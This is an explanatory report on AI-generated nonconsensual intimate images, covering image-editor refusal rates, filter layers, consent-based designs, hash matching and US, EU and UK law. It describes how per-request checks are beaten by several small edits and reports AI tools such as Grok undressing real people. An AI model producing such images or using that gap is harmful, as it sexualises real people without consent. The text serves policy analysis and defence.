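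The researchers also tried the harmful instructions on 200 everyday photos unrelated to any risk category. Gemini refused about as often as before, but the refusal rate of OpenAI's editor fell to 68.5%. This matters for nudification, which nearly always starts from an everyday photo. However, the instructions were general enough to fit all 11 categories, so none of these percentages measures how often the tools refuse requests to undress someone.

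These checks block some legitimate requests. Gemini blocked 14.0% of harmless edits and OpenAI's editor blocked 11.5%, though the rates were only 3.6% and 0.7% on the everyday photos. Both also refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or hide something in an unsafe picture, which could affect someone who wants to cover a face before giving the picture to the police as evidence.

An instruction check also depends on what its designers consider intimate. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that The Guardian tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI by asking them to edit simulated portraits. Several removed the women's head coverings but refused some requests to remove a dress.

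### Why checking one request at a time fails

Many abusive pictures result from several modest changes, none of which would alarm a moderator. A check that evaluates one request at a time compares the instruction with the current picture, which earlier requests may already have altered, rather than with the original.

Suppose a provider could score how sexualised a picture is from 0 to 100, and refused any request that raised the score by more than 10. Six requests that each add 9 points would take an ordinary photo from 0 to 54 without a refusal. If the provider measured the change from the original photo instead, it would refuse the second request, because the total increase would be 18.

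Most of the confirmed cases on X combined several kinds of edit, sometimes in a single message. Fontana and colleagues therefore want X to review the whole exchange, including the original photo, any second picture the user attached, and the result, before Grok posts anything.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new step that analyses the uploaded picture and the instruction together to look for malicious edits. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the step also covers earlier requests in the same conversation.

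Judging the whole conversation takes more computing for each request, and the provider has to keep the original photo until the conversation ends. The provider can compare only the edits people make inside its own product.

### What the model learned to draw

Developers can remove explicit pictures from the training data so that the model never learns to draw them well. DeepNude, which could not draw a naked man, is an unintended example of how gaps in training data limit what a model can draw. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data.

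Filtering training data is an imperfect safeguard. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered the data. Removing nudity from the data may also make a model worse at life drawing or medical illustration.

Developers can also train a model to respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture. In the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, a reasoning model trained to do this works on the request before the picture appears. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) compares this mode with the standard one, using 3,112 prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce pictures that break its rules on sex, violence and other subjects. The standard mode broke the rules in 22.0% of its pictures and thinking mode in 6.7%.

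The downloadable Qwen model returned a picture for every one of the 5,940 requests that Yang and colleagues sent it, while Alibaba's hosted version blocked 7.2% of the harmful instructions. That protection came from the service around the model, so people who download the model don't get it. Yang and colleagues did not judge the pictures, so some may have been harmless despite the instructions.

### Checks on the finished picture

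A check on the finished image can catch what earlier checks missed, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. OpenAI's April figures are unusually useful because they report each layer of checks separately. An AI model judged each image ten times to decide whether it broke the rules, and OpenAI then looked at which checks would have caught it.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
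|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the check on the instruction | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two checks fail on somewhat similar cases. If their mistakes had been independent, about 20 of the 685 pictures in standard mode would have got past both (685 × 0.127 × 0.228), but 27 did. In thinking mode the model made fewer bad pictures, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, probably because fewer easy cases were left to catch. The final rates in the two modes are almost the same.

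In September, OpenAI reported results for sexual content alone. The two new versions of its image model showed the user a rule-breaking picture for 0.52% and 1.04% of prompts, compared with 2.07% for the April model. Those percentages would fit one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. If the best version failed once in 193 prompts, its true failure rate for prompts of this kind could be nearly 3%.

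OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, using prompts it designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get such pictures. It also doesn't report how many innocent requests the same checks block, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off it has made.

Software may be unable to tell a nude picture of an invented woman from one of somebody's colleague, and better classifiers can't solve this problem. A provider that allows nudity of invented people, as xAI does, therefore has to recognise which people are real. Forbidding all nudity removes that need but also restricts artists and consenting adults.

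### What a good filter does to a million edits

Even an accurate filter blocks many innocent people when abuse is rare. Suppose people make 1 million edits and 3% of them are abusive, close to the share Fontana and colleagues found on X after the January restrictions. A filter that catches 98% of the abusive edits and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would catch 29,400 abusive edits and wrongly flag 19,400 legitimate ones.

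- There are 30,000 abusive edits. The filter stops 29,400 and misses 600.
- There are 970,000 innocent edits. The filter blocks 19,400 of them.

Of the 48,800 edits that the filter blocks, 40% are therefore innocent. The result depends heavily on how common the abuse is.

| Abusive share of 1 million edits | Abusive edits stopped | Abusive edits missed | Innocent edits blocked | Blocked edits that were abusive |
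|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 3% | 29,400 | 600 | 19,400 | 60% |
| 0.3% | 2,940 | 60 | 19,940 | 13% |

The middle row is realistic. A researcher who checked the conversations flagged by Fontana and colleagues' AI model agreed with 58% of the flags, and the false alarms were about 2.3% of the non-abusive conversations. The 98% catch rate is more doubtful. The model caught about that share in a test, but half of the test conversations were ones it had already flagged, which makes missed cases look rarer than they are. The abusive share of requests would also be above 3% if Grok refused many of the abusive ones.

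The filter is clearly worth having despite its 19,400 wrong refusals, because a wrongly refused user usually rewords the request or gives up on one picture, whereas each abusive edit that gets through sexualises a real person. A provider could justify an even stricter filter on the same grounds. But wrong refusals don't fall evenly on users. If they fell at random, someone who made ten innocent edits would have an 18% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but a shop that sells swimwear may get refusals all day while someone who edits landscapes never sees one.

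The same arithmetic is a strong argument against automatic punishment, so a person needs to review an account before the provider bans it. If X suspended every account at its first flag, about four in ten suspensions would be mistakes, and losing an account is much worse than losing a picture. Waiting for several flags helps less than expected, because the swimwear shop would collect them too.

### Logs, bans, watermarks and warnings

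**Logs** let a provider see patterns that single requests don't show, and they may help the police. But if they include photos, they also put the people pictured at risk, because stored pictures can leak. Daffalla and colleagues found 98 face-swap apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data. Thirty of the developers said they would delete it immediately, 44 said they would keep it for a limited time, and nine said they would keep it indefinitely. Immediate deletion is better for most people, but it makes it harder for a victim to prove where a picture came from. A compromise would be to delete the photo but keep a record of the account, the time and a short digital fingerprint of the result.

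**Bans** could prevent many of the images on X, where a few accounts made many of them. CIR also recommends extra review or a temporary restriction for new accounts that immediately send many sexualised requests. OpenAI's system cards mention suspending accounts for repeated misuse involving biological weapons, but for sexual images they refer more vaguely to "monitoring and enforcement".

**Watermarks and labels** are added after a picture is made, so they can trace misuse but not prevent it. OpenAI now uses both C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a record of a picture's origin to the file, and Google DeepMind's SynthID, which hides a signal in the picture itself. OpenAI added SynthID because each method makes up for weaknesses in the other. Neither system card includes a test of how often the hidden signal survives cropping or compression.

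A reliable mark on AI-generated images would give a victim evidence that a picture is fake, but only if she had software that could read it and the company whose tool made the image added the mark.

**Deterrence messages** warn users, when they make a request, that the act is harmful or illegal. They cost developers almost nothing and bother few innocent people, though the studies of nudify sites and face-swap apps did not measure whether they deter anyone. Daffalla and colleagues recommend them especially to developers who allow explicit pictures and so can't rely on a nudity filter. A warning would also be a sensible response to a doubtful score, since a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken refusal.

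### Designs that start from consent

All of these checks try to recognise abuse. A different approach is to edit nobody's likeness until that person has agreed.

Sora was the most prominent attempt to build safeguards into the product. When OpenAI launched the app in September 2025, users who wanted to appear in videos followed instructions that verified their identity and created a "cameo", which they could then share with others. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that people downloaded the app more than a million times in about a week and a half.

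The feature no longer exists in that form. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website ended on 26 April. The company set 24 September as the closing date for the version offered to outside developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. MacRumors also attributes some of the loss of interest to later limits on celebrity videos. Neither reason suggests that enrolment itself failed.

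Sora users still made deepfakes of celebrities, including dead people who could not have enrolled. The model had presumably learned those faces in training, so it didn't need a cameo. OpenAI then barred celebrity likenesses without express consent. Enrolment protects famous people only if the product also refuses to depict anyone who hasn't enrolled. It protects private individuals more easily, because the model doesn't know their faces and the app wouldn't accept photos of them.

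The other weakness is that people who shared a cameo agreed to a category of use rather than to particular videos. That may be enough for a clip of a friend on a skateboard, but not for a sexual picture.

Adult platforms such as OnlyFans check the identity of the people in uploads. The same check on a nudify service would stop nearly everyone who uses it on classmates and former partners, because the target would have to take part in it.

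Gibson and colleagues warn that storing sensitive identity records creates a privacy risk, and in this case the records would be kept alongside nude pictures. Two AI image services have already each left more than a million files open to the public.

A lighter design would ask the user for a live selfie, compare it with the uploaded photo and then delete both. The company would not need the user's name or a permanent record. This would protect third parties about as well as document checks do, as long as nobody could fool the camera. Users could edit a partner's picture only if the partner was there, and some would fail the match with an old photo of themselves. These limits seem reasonable for explicit editing but not for ordinary photo editing, since people often edit photos they are not in.

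### How the major providers compare

The big companies' written rules are more alike than their products.

| Provider | Written rule | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexual deepfakes of real people | The 2025 editor returned an image for 14.8% of requests with an unsafe sexual picture |
| Google | Bans sexually explicit content | The 2025 editor returned 24.4% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Bans sexual content | The hosted editor returned 38.1% and the downloadable model 100% |
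| xAI (Grok) | Bans explicit images of real people without their consent, but allows some nudity of invented adults | Grok's app and website made full nudity and sexual acts in early 2026 |

The first three results, from Yang and colleagues, count every returned image, including harmless ones such as a blurred version of the original. The Grok finding, from AI Forensics, isn't comparable with them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the problem persisted in June.

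Rules against harassment matter too, because a fake image of a colleague in a bikini may not count as sexual content. OpenAI and Google ban harassment explicitly, but Yang and colleagues found that Qwen's terms cover it only by implication.

CIR compares Grok with ChatGPT and Google's image tool, Nano Banana, and finds that abuse of the other two has been far less visible. It credits basic measures such as filtering prompts and marking images. These probably do help, but the comparison may miss some abuse because anything people make in a private ChatGPT conversation stays out of sight unless they share it.

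### Do downloadable models make safeguards pointless?

A safeguard works only when someone else runs the software for the user, so it has no effect on a person who runs one of the almost 35,000 downloadable likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Ding and colleagues report that people are now adapting video models in the same way.

The companies that host and release such models have tightened their rules. Civitai, one of the main hosts, banned models of real people in May 2025. Daffalla and colleagues note that the policy for Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of this misuse, now prohibits making synthetic nonconsensual intimate imagery. Neither rule removes files that people already have, and 4chan users were still sharing files for imitating celebrities in the months after Civitai's ban.

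But most people don't work this way. Even on 4chan, fewer than a fifth of the named users whom researchers could follow went from chatting or asking for pictures to posting their own. Grok is stronger evidence, because strangers began producing sexualised pictures by the million only after X let users edit any photo with a single reply, although free image models had been available for more than three years. If downloadable models had already met the demand, Grok's feature would have changed little.

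The objection is harder to answer for nudify sites. They are hosted tools too, and some of them run on downloadable models, so a person whom ChatGPT refuses can use one without a graphics card. He needs only a search engine and perhaps a dollar. Safeguards in mainstream products therefore protect people only when users don't look for a nudify site or can't find one. Some users surely won't look, since much of this abuse begins with a tool that happened to be at hand.

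Nobody has measured how many users switch to other tools after one adds restrictions. A jump in visits to nudify sites in the weeks after X's January restrictions would suggest that Grok's users had moved there. ISD has traffic estimates for that winter but published them as a three-month total, which hides any such jump.

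## Finding and removing images after they are posted

Someone who finds a synthetic nude of herself online should save a screenshot, the web address, the account name and the date before she reports it. The police, a lawyer or an employer may need this evidence later, and a successful report removes the post. Saving a sexual picture of a child can be a crime, even for a parent or teacher, so in those cases it is safer to note the address and account name and report them to the police or a child-protection hotline without saving the picture.

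A victim has to report the image to every site that carries it, ask search engines to drop the links, and register a digital fingerprint of it so that companies can block copies. Some victims pay for help and risk being misled. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued a company that sold "sextortion relief". The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

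### A test of two kinds of report

Before the United States had a removal law, a platform's response could depend on which form the victim filled in. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated five realistic pictures of women nude from the waist up, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five, for a total of 50 posts.

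The researchers posed as the women pictured and reported half the posts under X's policy on nonconsensual nudity. They reported the other half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing copies promptly.

| | Nudity report | Copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed within 21 days | 0 | 25 |
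| Time to removal | None removed | 13 to 25 hours (mean 20.3) |
| Effect on the five posting accounts | None | Temporary suspension |
| Details the form required | Name, email address, official ID | Name, email address, street address |

Both groups contained the same five pictures, so the pictures can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that a federal law backed the copyright claims, while only X's own rules backed the other reports. If X had been removing 12% of posts reported under its own rules, the chance of 25 reports in a row without a removal would have been about 4%. The reports weren't fully independent, though, because X seemed to handle them in batches. The posts averaged only about eight views, and X might have acted faster on a picture that thousands of people had seen.

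Copyright is still a poor remedy for most victims. X passes the claimant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, which is dangerous if that person is a stalker. The claimant must also own the copyright, which usually belongs to whoever took the photo, so a girl whose classmate altered her yearbook picture probably has no claim. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by some of the same researchers, describes the DMCA as ineffective for intimate images. In the audit's pretests, a copyright claim against one post didn't remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both.

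### What victims say about reporting

The audit measured X's response but not what reporting is like for a real person. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) studied that experience in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewing 13 American adults between April and August 2025. The cases they describe in most detail involved real photos, but victims of synthetic NCII generally have to use the same reporting systems.

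Several interviewees found that protecting themselves made reporting harder. One woman had repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share her nude photos, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, she had deleted his messages because she couldn't bear to see them, so she no longer had the evidence she needed to report him. When she reported another abuser there, who had offered her money for sexual pictures while she was a minor, moderators locked her out for several days, citing "teen self-endangerment".

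The forms also made people choose one kind of violation. Someone stole one interviewee's erotic photos, impersonated them on Instagram and used a website to solicit sex from their followers. The interviewee searched online for advice on whether impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content was most likely to get a response, then asked friends to report the account too. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days.

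Platforms usually left the pictures up while they reviewed reports. Tumblr took two weeks to act on one woman's images, and by then people had copied them to other sites. Interviewees with lawyers got better responses, but one lawyer still needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in different states to find out from Instagram who had been messaging a client's acquaintances.

Three people could stop reporting within about half a day, while others needed up to two or three years, and two were still reporting. The researchers recruited partly through an advocacy organisation and accounts that victims follow, so severe cases are probably overrepresented. They also missed people who gave up before filing a report.

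A platform can also appear to remove reported content while hiding it only from the person who reported it. Harvard University's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) criticises this practice, and Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges it in her lawsuit over Grok's pictures. This design is bad for NCII because the victim mainly fears that other people will see the image, and she can no longer check whether they can.

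### Removing links from search results

Search engines have their own forms for requesting the removal of intimate images. Delisting takes a page out of the search results but leaves it online, so anyone with the address can still open it. It is still worth doing, because an employer or a new acquaintance is more likely to search for the victim's name than to visit an abuse site.

One interviewee, whose photos leaked in a Snapchat breach, asked Google to remove links to them. The websites noticed and uploaded the photos again, so the interviewee completed Google's request form four to six times, at one point every two or three days. The interviewee no longer had the photos on their phone, so each request meant finding them on the abuse site, taking screenshots and sending those to Google, while worrying that somebody might hack Google and steal them.

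### Fingerprints made on the victim's own device

Hash matching finds copies of a known image by comparing short digital fingerprints, called hashes, instead of the images themselves, so victims don't have to send the picture to anyone. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, does this for adults. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States runs a similar service for minors called Take It Down, which is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

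For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, and the picture stays there.
2. Software in her browser shrinks it to a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels and measures how strongly each of 256 broad patterns of light and dark appears in it.
3. Each measurement becomes a 1 if it is above the middle value of the set and a 0 if it is not. The resulting string of 256 digits is the hash.
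4. The browser sends only the hash to StopNCII, which shares it with participating companies. They compute hashes for pictures on their own services and look for matches.

The hash is far too short for anyone to rebuild the photo in detail. The usual advice is to count two hashes as a match if they differ in at most 31 of their 256 digits. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 by chance. A resized or compressed copy normally stays within the 31-digit limit, but heavier edits can exceed it. Qiwei and colleagues point out in the audit paper that people can get past the filters by uploading edited versions.

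A newly generated picture is harder to match. If an abuser starts from another photo of the same woman, the pose, background and lighting change, and so does nearly every pattern the software measures. The new hash is no closer to the old one than the hash of a stranger's picture would be. A second attempt from the same photo keeps the face and background but has a newly invented body, so it may or may not match. Each new variant takes the abuser very little effort, and the victim has to find and hash it separately.

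She also needs a copy of the file to register it, so a girl who has only heard that a picture of her is going round a group chat can't use the service. The service is probably most useful to a woman whose blackmailer has sent her the fake, because she can register it before anyone posts it. Companies can't match pictures in end-to-end encrypted messages because they can't see them.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

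The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both the people who post these images and the platforms that carry them. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately. They make it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. The law also prohibits threatening to publish such an image to intimidate or extort someone, but it does not criminalize making an image and keeping it.

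Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, a valid request needs:

- the signature of the person depicted or someone she has authorised;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
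- a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual;
- contact details.

Orrick notes that nobody yet knows exactly what "reasonable efforts" requires. A newly generated variant is not an identical copy, so the person depicted would have to report it separately.

The FTC, which enforces this part of the law, tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, to give each request a number, and to explain any refusal. It also recommends hashing removed images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII. If a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours, the victim can complain to the FTC on a dedicated website.

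A two-day deadline is a great improvement on X's record in 2024, but it is slow for this kind of harm. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours. The two days also start when someone requests removal, not when the image is posted. The deadline does little for teenage victims, because teenagers often share the images in posts that disappear on their own.

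A "covered platform" is a site, app or online service that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for users' content or publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. Social networks, messaging apps and image-sharing sites therefore count. According to Mondaq's *May 19 deadline for Take It Down Act compliance*, nonprofit organisations are also covered, but broadband and email providers are not. A search engine doesn't obviously meet either condition, so delisting may remain voluntary.

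### False and abusive requests

The main criticism of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that people will use it to remove lawful pictures. Copyright law lets someone whose post is removed contest the claim, and sue if it was knowingly false. The Act provides neither remedy. It protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but a platform that wrongly refuses a request risks a penalty of up to $53,088. A cautious company therefore has good reason to remove anything reported, including a sex worker's consensual pictures or a newsworthy photo of a politician. Li Qiwei, who led the X audit, warns of "collateral damage" in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026).

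In 2018, two laws known as SESTA-FOSTA made platforms liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking, and Tumblr responded by banning all nude content. One of the 13 interviewees had tried for years to get her images off Tumblr, and the ban finally removed them. But several of the others described making or sharing consensual sexual images as part of their recovery, and bans like Tumblr's remove those images too.

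Supporters can answer that anyone who files a false request leaves a signature and contact details, and that a platform can safely refuse a request about a picture that plainly contains no nudity or sexual conduct. Wrongly leaving a nude up also does more lasting harm than wrongly removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the lawful picture but can't recall a nude that hundreds of people have already saved. And without legal pressure, X removed none of the 25 pictures reported for nudity. These are strong arguments for a deadline, but they don't explain why the Act has no appeals process. Congress could have let posters contest a request while the image stayed down, with very little harm to victims.

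### Enforcement so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X, Snapchat and Discord, to remind them of their duties. On 20 May 2026, the day after enforcement began, the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It wrote that the companies appeared to be violating the Act by giving victims no way to request removal.

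In June the Justice Department seized websites that published synthetic nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Closing a whole site can do more than thousands of individual removal requests. Ding and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 because a company withdrew an essential service. The shutdown came two weeks before the Act became law.

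Early evidence on whether the law deters people is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make synthetic NCII. That research dates from early 2026 at the latest, before the platforms' duties began, so it can't show whether the 48-hour rule works.

### Tools that make images but do not host them

A removal duty applies only after someone publishes an image. A nudify site typically delivers the image to one customer, who downloads it, so the woman depicted has no web address to put in a removal request, and the site may have no public copy to remove. If the customer posts the image on Instagram, Instagram has to take it down, but the nudify site can still make more.

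FTC staff took a broader view of the law in their letters. They wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform, and objected that victims could not request the removal of images "appearing on the platform" (FTC, 2026). This view is reasonable for a site with a public gallery but less convincing for one that only sends files to customers, and staff noted that the letters are not a formal determination. Even if the FTC is right, an operator could comply by adding a removal form, as some already have, and keep selling.

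The Take It Down Act requires X to remove a nude that Grok has posted once the victim sends a valid request, but it does not require Grok to refuse the next user who asks for one. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not apply to most of the bikini pictures from January 2026. Ding and colleagues conclude that the federal law applies only to the channels that distribute these images, and they found that only five of the 63 state laws they read explicitly target technology companies.

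## Bans on the tools and what they have changed

Removal laws don't affect the software that made an image, so some governments have begun to ban the tools. The European Union's ban, part of its AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said that victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Most of the largest nudify sites were still open on the day the ban took effect.

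### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented.

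A depiction is "realistic" if the person looks or sounds credible, even if the setting is absurd. The body doesn't have to match the person's real one, so an operator can't avoid the ban by arguing that its software invented the body. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

The ban also leaves out pictures that show no intimate parts, which the regulation's preamble lists as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. This protects the virtual fitting rooms that clothes shops use, but it also means that the ban doesn't cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini. The ban would probably not have covered most of the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, since fewer than half involved added nudity. In 14.7% of cases, the request was to change a fabric or make it more transparent, which the ban might or might not cover.

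Edits to a picture that is already intimate are exempt if they don't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. The examples in the preamble are harmless, such as a new background or better contrast. But a developer might argue that the exemption also covers a face-swap app, because a swap can start from a nude body and expose no more of it. That argument is probably wrong, since the swap produces an intimate picture of somebody who wasn't in the original, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle the point.

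EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and attached it to a package meant to simplify the AI Act, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. This complaint about process doesn't show that the ban is a bad idea, but a slower process might have caught the face-swap ambiguity and given companies the guidelines before they had to comply.

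### Dual-use apps and the safeguards condition

The ban applies to a company that offers a system in the EU in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such images.
- The images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or functions, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

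The ban covers nudify sites because of their intended purpose. Such a site can stay legal only if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, a standard that a checkbox can hardly meet.

The safeguards condition extends the EU rule to dual-use apps. An ordinary user could make a nude swap with the basic function of any of the 109 face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues rated unsafe, and any developer who followed the news could have foreseen this. If those apps are still on sale in the EU without a filter, they appear to be illegal, whatever their store descriptions say. Daffalla and colleagues had called on lawmakers to require safety filters, and the EU rule nearly does so, though it doesn't prescribe a particular one.

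The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts, checking finished pictures and acting on complaints. By its standard, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Article 5 is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. No filter is perfect, and a failure rate like the 0.9% in OpenAI's April tests might be a sufficient reduction, but a regulator could dispute whether it is reliable prevention.

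A company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, so it can't ignore users who get around the filter it installed at launch. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that people can get around the prompt filters of OpenAI and Google too.

Downloadable models are harder to regulate because their developers can't see or stop what people do with their copies. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin nonprofit, urged lawmakers to hold providers liable only if they neither add adequate safeguards nor act on misuse. It feared that holding open-source developers liable for every possible abuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text largely follows this approach. According to Koever, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing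 its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. That seems fair, but the person may be known only by an anonymous account on a file-sharing site.

The AI Act's rule against using a banned system applies only to "deployers", a term the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore probably doesn't break this ban, though the company that supplied the app may. National criminal law covers the pupil, and it differs between countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, an EU directive on violence against women will require every member state, from 2027, to criminalise producing or altering such material and then making it accessible to the public. That would not cover an image that stays on one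 phone.

### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The lower cap was meant to protect start-ups, but it also helps nudify operators. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated that 85 nudify websites together earned at most $36 million a year, or about $424,000 each on average. Seven per cent of that is roughly $30,000. A few sites probably earn far more than the average, but for most operators that qualify as small businesses, the largest fine would be a modest expense. An order to leave the market would cost them much more, if an authority could find them and enforce it.

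Each member state appoints its own authority to enforce the ban. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, its telecoms and energy regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, according to Koever. But Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, found in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had still not appointed an authority when the ban began, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

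The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in very large platforms, so it presumably supervises Grok on X. For embedded systems, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessment that the platform must already carry out under the Digital Services Act. X's first three risk reports did not mention Grok.

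The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Google Search, the Apple App Store and Meta whether they had assessed the risk that their services fuel gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request for information is an early step and implies no finding against a company. The question about minors is well chosen. Bot Mutiny also reports a Tech Transparency Project test in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds downloaded 135 nudify apps from Google Play and the Apple App Store.

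### The first day of the ban

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz could open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from both Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most of the ten also made free nude versions of the pair's pictures of invented people. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition."

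Regulators could not reasonably have been expected to close a site on the first day, so the audit can't show that the ban has failed. It does show that few operators complied in advance, although the ban's text had been public since July. Two of the ten sites are registered in the EU or connected to it, according to Bot Mutiny, and the other eight are run from outside. Those two are the obvious place for regulators to start, and the authorities will have a much weaker excuse if the two sites are still open after several months.

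The ban protects identifiable people, so undressing the nonexistent people in the test pictures isn't a violation in itself. The better evidence against the sites is that they offer to undress people in uploaded photos and appear to rely on the customer's word that the person agreed.

### Britain's criminal offences

The United Kingdom has criminalised both making the images and supplying the tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, but the offences did not take effect until 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. According to *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government eventually moved quickly because of the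 Grok controversy.

Someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner and never shows it to anybody can therefore commit a crime in Britain, though not under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act. British law closes a large gap on paper, but the police will usually learn that the image exists only after somebody has shared it or used it as a threat.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added the offence aimed at the tools. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers described the clause as a ban on nudification tools. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying a generator of such images. The law firm Lawtons explains that contributing to the creation of the software is enough, and that the "thing" supplied can be a program, electronic information or an online service. The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, so a British operator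 can't avoid it just by moving the servers. It is much less useful against a foreigner who works from another country.

| Law | Who can break it | Does it cover an image that nobody shares? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Companies that supply a banned system, and professional users | Yes | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| EU directive | People who make such material and publish it | No | Due to apply from 2027 |
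| UK creation offences | People who make an image or ask for one | Yes | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK tool offence | People and companies that make or supply a generator | Yes, and it needs no finished image | Enacted; police guidance published |
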